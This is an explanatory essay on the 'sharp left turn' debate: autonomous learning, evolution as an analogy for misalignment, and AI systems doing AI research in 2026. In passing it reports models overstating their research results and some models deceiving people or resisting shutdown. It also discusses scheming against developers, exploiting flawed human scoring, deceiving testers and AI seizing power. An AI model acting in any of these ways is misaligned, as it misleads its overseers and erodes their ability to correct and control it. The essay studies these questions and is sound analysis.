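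Byrnes calls this ability autonomous learning. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without being given any new data. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess within days by playing against itself, which it could learn from because the rules of the game determine who has won. In the comments on Pope's essay in 2023, Byrnes proposed that a fast takeoff might begin when somebody got autonomous learning to work reliably in language models.

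Pope replied, in a passage Byrnes quotes, that autonomous learning in general needs a gap between generating and discriminating. A system must be better at telling good outputs from bad ones than at producing good ones. The system produces many outputs, scores them, trains on the better ones and repeats. It can improve until it reaches the limit of its own judgment, though its judgment may also get better along the way.

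Suppose a model answers 10% of questions correctly, and its judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Among the accepted answers, right and wrong are then equally common. If the model learns to answer as well as the set it trains on, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by nine:

1:9 → 1:1 → 9:1 → 81:1

Mowshowitz suspects that a system only needs some ability to recognize useful outputs, whether or not recognizing them is easier than producing them. The calculation supports this, since any judge that is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one improves the odds, and only a judge that accepts both equally often would leave them unchanged. But the calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge always accepts the same kind of wrong answer, training will teach the model to give it.

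Byrnes adds that people's judgment improves even when nobody can tell them the right answer. Mathematicians developed a sense of which ideas were promising long before computers could check proofs. This matters in fields such as philosophy, military strategy and business, where no reliable checker exists. He also thinks Pope puts too much weight on new data. Scientists need good judgment to choose and interpret data, he argues, and some have learned far more than others from the same amount of measurement.

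Another commenter doubted that autonomous learning deserved special attention. They argued that developers can train on human data as long as good data lasts, and that a sudden takeoff would need a sudden large improvement in algorithms with either method.

### Long chains of reasoning

Pope's evidence that developers gain little from extra computing power in an inner loop came from a meta-learning method and the tuning of GPT-4, and it reflects the state of AI training in 2023. Developers have since trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In a typical setup, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful chains more likely. With 1,000 attempts of 10,000 words each, the model would write ten million words per adjustment.

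In the comments on Pope's essay, one reader asked another whether this had revived the comparison with evolution, and suggested that very long chains on hard problems pretty much met Pope's three conditions. The second reader, who had said the essay persuaded them to give up the standard evolution analogies, replied rather than Pope.

The reply gave two reasons why a chain of reasoning is unlike an animal's life. Training can change the model in response to what the chain contains, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps what it has learned from one chain to the next, including anything about human values. The same reader expected developers to move to reasoning in a form other than human language, which would make the reasoning harder to use in training.

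Both differences are real. Even when the program checks only the final answer, each adjustment makes the particular words that led to a correct answer more likely. Pope's suggested test for an accidental inner optimizer would also find nothing, because it looks for unusually frequent parameter updates, and reasoning doesn't change the parameters.

But like animal learning before culture, what a model learns while reasoning isn't passed on. Kulveit points out that if you explain something new to GPT-4, it doesn't retain it in a new conversation. Another commenter argued in Pope's defense that saving everything models learn from conversations would add little, because training used vastly more computing power than conversations did. Long reasoning weakens this defense because it shifts computing power to learning that models don't retain.

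### AI research by AIs in 2026

In mathematics, AI systems can get reliable feedback without new data. Byrnes explains that a model can search for plausible proofs while Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, confirms which ones are correct. Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof already worked this way when he wrote in 2025, and in principle they could keep improving without measurements of the outside world. But he points out that such perfect checkers exist only in narrow areas, so success in mathematics doesn't show that a model can judge its own ideas elsewhere.

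AI systems have so far had little success at inventing new training methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Models had to invent a method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had been exposed to that method. After experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

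The models could run experiments, so a shortage of data doesn't explain their failure. Their reports also overstated what they had achieved. A system trained on its own inflated assessments would learn the wrong lessons, which is the problem with Pope's loop when the judge is poor. This was one task with one human method for comparison, so models might do better on other research problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a similar weakness in July, when a test based on a complex board game suggested that AI systems struggle to learn from experience.

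AI systems already do a large share of AI research under human direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic said in June that its Claude models could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that humans made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, but that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help.

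In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimates capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

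A doubling is far smaller than the jump that culture produced, so Pope's prediction of a less abrupt takeoff has held up so far. But he expected progress to turn sharply upward only once AIs contributed more than humans. If AI accounts for most of a doubling, it adds between half and all of the earlier rate of progress, so it may only now be approaching that point.

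## What human indifference to genetic fitness shows about inner misalignment

To explain why alignment would fail in a sharp left turn, Soares relies on the fact that selection for genetic fitness produced minds that mostly don't care about it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue genetic fitness. For example, they use contraception.
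3. Therefore, training an AI on an objective need not produce a mind that wants that objective.

People draw conclusions of different strengths from these premises. The "need not" claim is modest, but Soares also expects the mismatch to be disastrous once a system becomes capable enough, and that claim requires much more support.

### Separate training runs

Pope rejects the comparison between human history and AI training. In his essay, cross-posted to the EA Forum as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he says the argument treats humans as a single system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. But brains train throughout life, on rewards and prediction errors, and a person born today was never trained in the ancestral environment. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore two systems of the same design, each trained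 from scratch on different data, so it is no surprise that they behave differently. Pope thinks human evolution provides no example of a single system that behaves well in training and badly after release. He considers learning within one lifetime a better guide to how an AI's values will generalize, though he adds that being more informative than evolution is a very low bar.

Mowshowitz asks why this should comfort anyone. If humans are fresh systems, then the goals a system ends up with depend heavily on its data, its training conditions and the capabilities it has along the way. Developers will keep changing all of these as they build more capable models. Pope finds this reply baffling because he cannot see where else a system's alignment would come from. In his view, programmers shape a model's alignment by choosing its data and training conditions, the same details that worry Mowshowitz.

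Some of the confusion came from the term "inner optimizer". Pope meant the brain's learning process, and he says its closest counterpart in AI is the ordinary training process, which developers control. Mowshowitz summarized Pope as saying that only the inner optimizer matters, which is alarming if the term means a mind that has formed inside a model, with goals its trainers did not choose.

| In humans | Counterpart in the analogy Pope criticizes | Counterpart in Pope's account |
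|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | SGD | The search for model designs and settings |
| Learning during a lifetime | A learner that forms inside the model | Training, including SGD and the data |
| An adult's values and intelligence | That learner's goals and abilities | The trained model's goals and abilities |

After Pope explained this, Mowshowitz agreed that he had confused the two senses and was probably still doing so. This did not make him more optimistic, because he expects large, rapid changes in both the power of the learning process and its data, and he and Pope think that different data can lead to very different alignment.

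Pope's objection succeeds against the claim that humans went through training and then deployment, but the argument can be restated to fit his account. Evolution settled on drives, such as hunger, that led to fitness in one environment, and the same drives lead to something other than fitness when a brain learns in a different environment. A developer who perfects a reward scheme on today's models and then uses it to train a stronger model on new data takes a similar risk. Unlike evolution, though, the developer can examine the new model before releasing it if each model is a separate training run.

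### Whether humans are a failure by evolution's standard

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that evolution succeeded in aligning humans with genetic fitness. He measures success by how many copies of a species' genes exist. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he says, humans score more than 10,000. There are about 8 billion people and 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, a ratio of between 27,000 and 80,000 to one. Cannell also argues that if intelligence tended to break alignment, archaeologists should have found the ruins of earlier species that became intelligent and stopped reproducing.

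The missing ruins are weak evidence. A commenter points out that intelligent species may be rare, in which case there would be few ruins either way. Cannell himself notes that nobody would be here to ask the question if such failures had been too common.

His critics also object to using population size as the measure of success, because selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which is different from favoring large populations. One critic, who writes as TekhneMakre, imagines a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, while each copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. The gene will spread to everyone, even if the species then dies out. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre says we should look at what people could do for their genes but don't. Few men are eager to donate sperm, and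 many couples who could raise children avoid conceiving. Cannell replies that most individuals in many species never reproduce, that such failures are part of how selection works, and that humanity has done well by any reasonable measure.

They largely agree on the facts. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the evolution argument sucks* says that humans produce babies at a rate far better than chance but far worse than the optimum, and that whether this counts as alignment is a matter of interpretation.

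In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) writes that humans regularly sacrifice fitness for other things, which he hopes nobody disputes. He asks readers whether they would agree to die and be replaced by something that used their atoms to spread their genes. A commenter adds that evolutionary psychologists have rejected the idea that animals maximize fitness since the late 1980s, when Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed that brains contain separate adaptations for handling things like food, mates and offspring.

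Soares's second claim is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way humans care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He accepts that people love their children, but thinks they would still love them if the children gave up their genomes. Love and genetic fitness coincided in the past, and he expects such goals to separate further as a mind gains more power to pursue them. He admits that this claim is more controversial. Human history also supports it less directly, because people's limited interest in fitness has not yet stopped them from multiplying.

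Cannell's optimism depends on there being many minds. A population can do well by evolution's standard even when most of its members don't, because individual differences average out. He accepts that this wouldn't help if the first AI to cross some threshold suddenly took over the world. He compares that to one medieval person taking over the world by magic, and gives a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by genetic fitness. He calls that a high risk of doom, though he thinks the scenario unlikely. Soares describes a similar scenario, so the size of the human population offers little reassurance about it.

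### Whether fitness was ever the target

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala (2023) disputes the first premise. He imagines a breeder who likes light-colored moths. All the moths with two copies of the "light" version of a gene breed, along with three quarters of those with one copy and half of those with none. In his example, the light version leaves 45 copies in the next generation for each copy in this one, and the dark version leaves 32.5. Those numbers are the two versions' fitnesses, but they only measure how strongly the breeder selected for color, which was the target.

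Sotala thinks natural selection works the same way, except that a changing environment determines which traits succeed. Dark peppered moths did better when soot blackened English cities, and light ones did better again when the air cleared. People still pursue the things that selection favored, including sex, having children and keeping them alive. He also doubts that contraception suddenly broke the link between sex and family size. People had long limited their families through infanticide and neglect, and foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers. He concludes that an AI selected consistently for one thing might pursue it more reliably than humans pursue the shifting mixture of things evolution selected them for.

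A commenter replied that reinforcement learning has shifting targets too. Early in training, the Go program AlphaGo might earn rewards for a tactic that beats weak opponents, then stop earning them once opponents learn to counter it. Sotala answered that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas evolution can reverse itself completely. For example, some bacteria benefit from making a toxin and its antidote until every surviving rival is immune, after which making either wastes energy. The commenter thought the two cases were alike, because the best way to win at Go changes with the opponent, just as the best way to leave descendants changes with the environment.

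Sotala accepts the weaker argument that a drive keeps operating when circumstances change, whatever it was originally good for, so good behavior in one setting doesn't guarantee good behavior in another. He rejects the stronger claim that evolution shows AIs will by default go catastrophically wrong. The commenter thinks the weaker argument is enough, because the more abstract human drives don't specify any particular action. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Once people learned how diseases worked, the curiosity, altruism and fear of death they had always had led them to eliminate smallpox, a dramatically new behavior that required a new ability but no new motive.

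Soares and TekhneMakre also agree that evolution cannot want anything. By the end of the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre no longer thought it made sense to call humans "misaligned" with evolution. Still, a process that selected very strongly for one thing produced minds that pursue another. One example shows that this can happen, but not how often it will. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the character Simplicia objects that developers train systems for very specific tasks, and that experience contradicts the idea that training cannot shape what a system does.

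### The story of Ev

Byrnes avoids several of these disputes by replacing evolution with an intelligent designer. In his story, a demigod called Ev set out 100,000 years ago to create humans who would score well on genetic fitness. She gave them a powerful ability to learn during their lives and added drives to guide it, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tested them in Africa as it was then, adjusted the details, left, and came back in 2025.

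Byrnes thinks the imagined designer of humans would have been astonished by how people behave today. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of their tattoos. Others dislike the drives she gave them and alter those drives, for example by taking Ozempic to reduce hunger. She wanted people to explore their surroundings, and some now stay indoors exploring video games. Early humans in Africa came close to maximizing their genetic fitness, although none of them explicitly wanted to. The lack of that desire mattered much more once people could transform the world around them.

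Ev stands for the programmers of a future AI, and a human lifetime of learning stands for its training. Pope's objection about separate training runs has less force here, because every modern human in the story is a fresh learner and Ev is still surprised. She is surprised because she chose the drives, but earlier humans created the world in which later ones learned. Byrnes thinks Ev would be even more shocked if she returned after another 100,000 years, because he expects humans to keep generating, selecting and accumulating ideas.

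It is less clear that Ev would be disappointed. Humans are not extinct, and most still want children. If their descendants replaced DNA with some other molecule, she might consider that a success or a catastrophe, depending on a detail of her goal that made no difference when she designed humans.

The comparison is weakest on supervision. Ev left her creations alone for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch and correct an AI as it works. Byrnes doubts that tests before release can give much confidence in a system that keeps learning, but he considers supervision during use a more important difference. He remains mostly pessimistic, partly because he doubts people will stay involved in every step as AIs become more autonomous.

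### The 2025 book and Carlsmith's answer

Yudkowsky and Soares still used natural selection as a main comparison in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good scores, and that new technology will reveal how strange those drives are, as condoms did for the human sex drive. Ice cream likewise revealed peculiarities of human taste that would have been hard to predict from ancestral diets. Because there will be so many drives, they expect at least one to be open-ended, so that an AI could always get a little more of what it wants by using more matter and energy.

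The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticized this argument in an essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic. He points out that natural selection could not have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because people lacked the concept until recently. (Yudkowsky's early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* also notes that nobody had it before the 20th century.) Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean from human text early in training. This knowledge doesn't make them honest, but Carlsmith thinks it makes an honest motive more likely to form. Developers can also deliberately test for unwanted motives. He thinks suitable tests on ancestral humans would have shown quite clearly that they did not value fitness for its own sake.

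Carlsmith mainly disagrees about how accurate an AI's motives need to be. He accepts that an AI that reshapes the whole future to fit its goals would need exactly the right ones. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, which he thinks leaves more room for error. He imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in certain other cases. The difference is catastrophic only if it leads the AI to seize power in a situation it actually meets. Similarly, image classifiers can be reliable enough at recognizing new pictures of cats even though they make some mistakes no human would.

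Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of objection by arguing that a superintelligent AI would have so many more options that it would constantly face situations radically unlike its training. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to avoid such a large shift by increasing a model's capabilities only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then training and testing it at its new level. But he worries that a model might deceive its testers, and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives in AIs that are smarter than people.

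### Whether alignment survives capability gains

Carlsmith's proposal needs alignment methods to keep working as models improve, and Pope predicts that they will. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs of technique and advance. One technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. If developers perfected it on models trained under OpenAI's original scaling laws, he expects it would work well on models trained under the newer Chinchilla laws. Adding a document retrieval system to a model might disrupt some of the technique's settings, but he thinks ordinary engineering would solve that. He adds that the researchers behind these advances were not trying to keep older alignment methods working.

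Pope makes an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure. He also thinks it is riskier for AIs to refine their own training data, because feedback loops could make their values diverge from human ones. All of this is a forecast, which he urges researchers to test by picking pairs at random and measuring the interference.

Mowshowitz grants that the success of current techniques is some evidence, since they could have failed. But people who expect alignment to break at high levels of capability also expect it to hold at lower ones. Pope had suggested learning about the risks of a fast takeoff from experiments on current systems. Mowshowitz says this "assumes the conclusion", because it presumes that the results will apply to dangerously general systems. Pope answered that he was making a narrower point, that AI research done by AIs would not in itself cause misalignment.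 Mowshowitz apologized for misreading him but asked why Pope would say that techniques "already generalize" unless he expected them to continue to.

One commenter supported Pope, saying that more capable systems had so far been easier to work with in almost every way. Another replied that this would stop being true if a system were scheming against its developers. A more capable model can also do worse under the same training method if it gets better at exploiting flaws in how people score it.

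Carlsmith thinks that people who worry about alignment often treat bizarre behavior in existing models as evidence that alignment is hard, without treating the scarcity of such behavior as evidence that it is easy. In his view, fairly basic training methods have produced good behavior that carries over reasonably well to situations unlike the training data. Some models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, but mostly for reasons that people can understand, such as completing a task. When he wrote, he had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

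None of this tests a sharp left turn directly. Soares predicts that alignment will fail when a system suddenly becomes general enough to threaten the whole world, and the models Carlsmith describes had not made such a leap. Their good behavior is consistent with both Soares's prediction and Pope's, and their occasional bad behavior doesn't refute Pope, since he expected some interference between new capabilities and old alignment methods.
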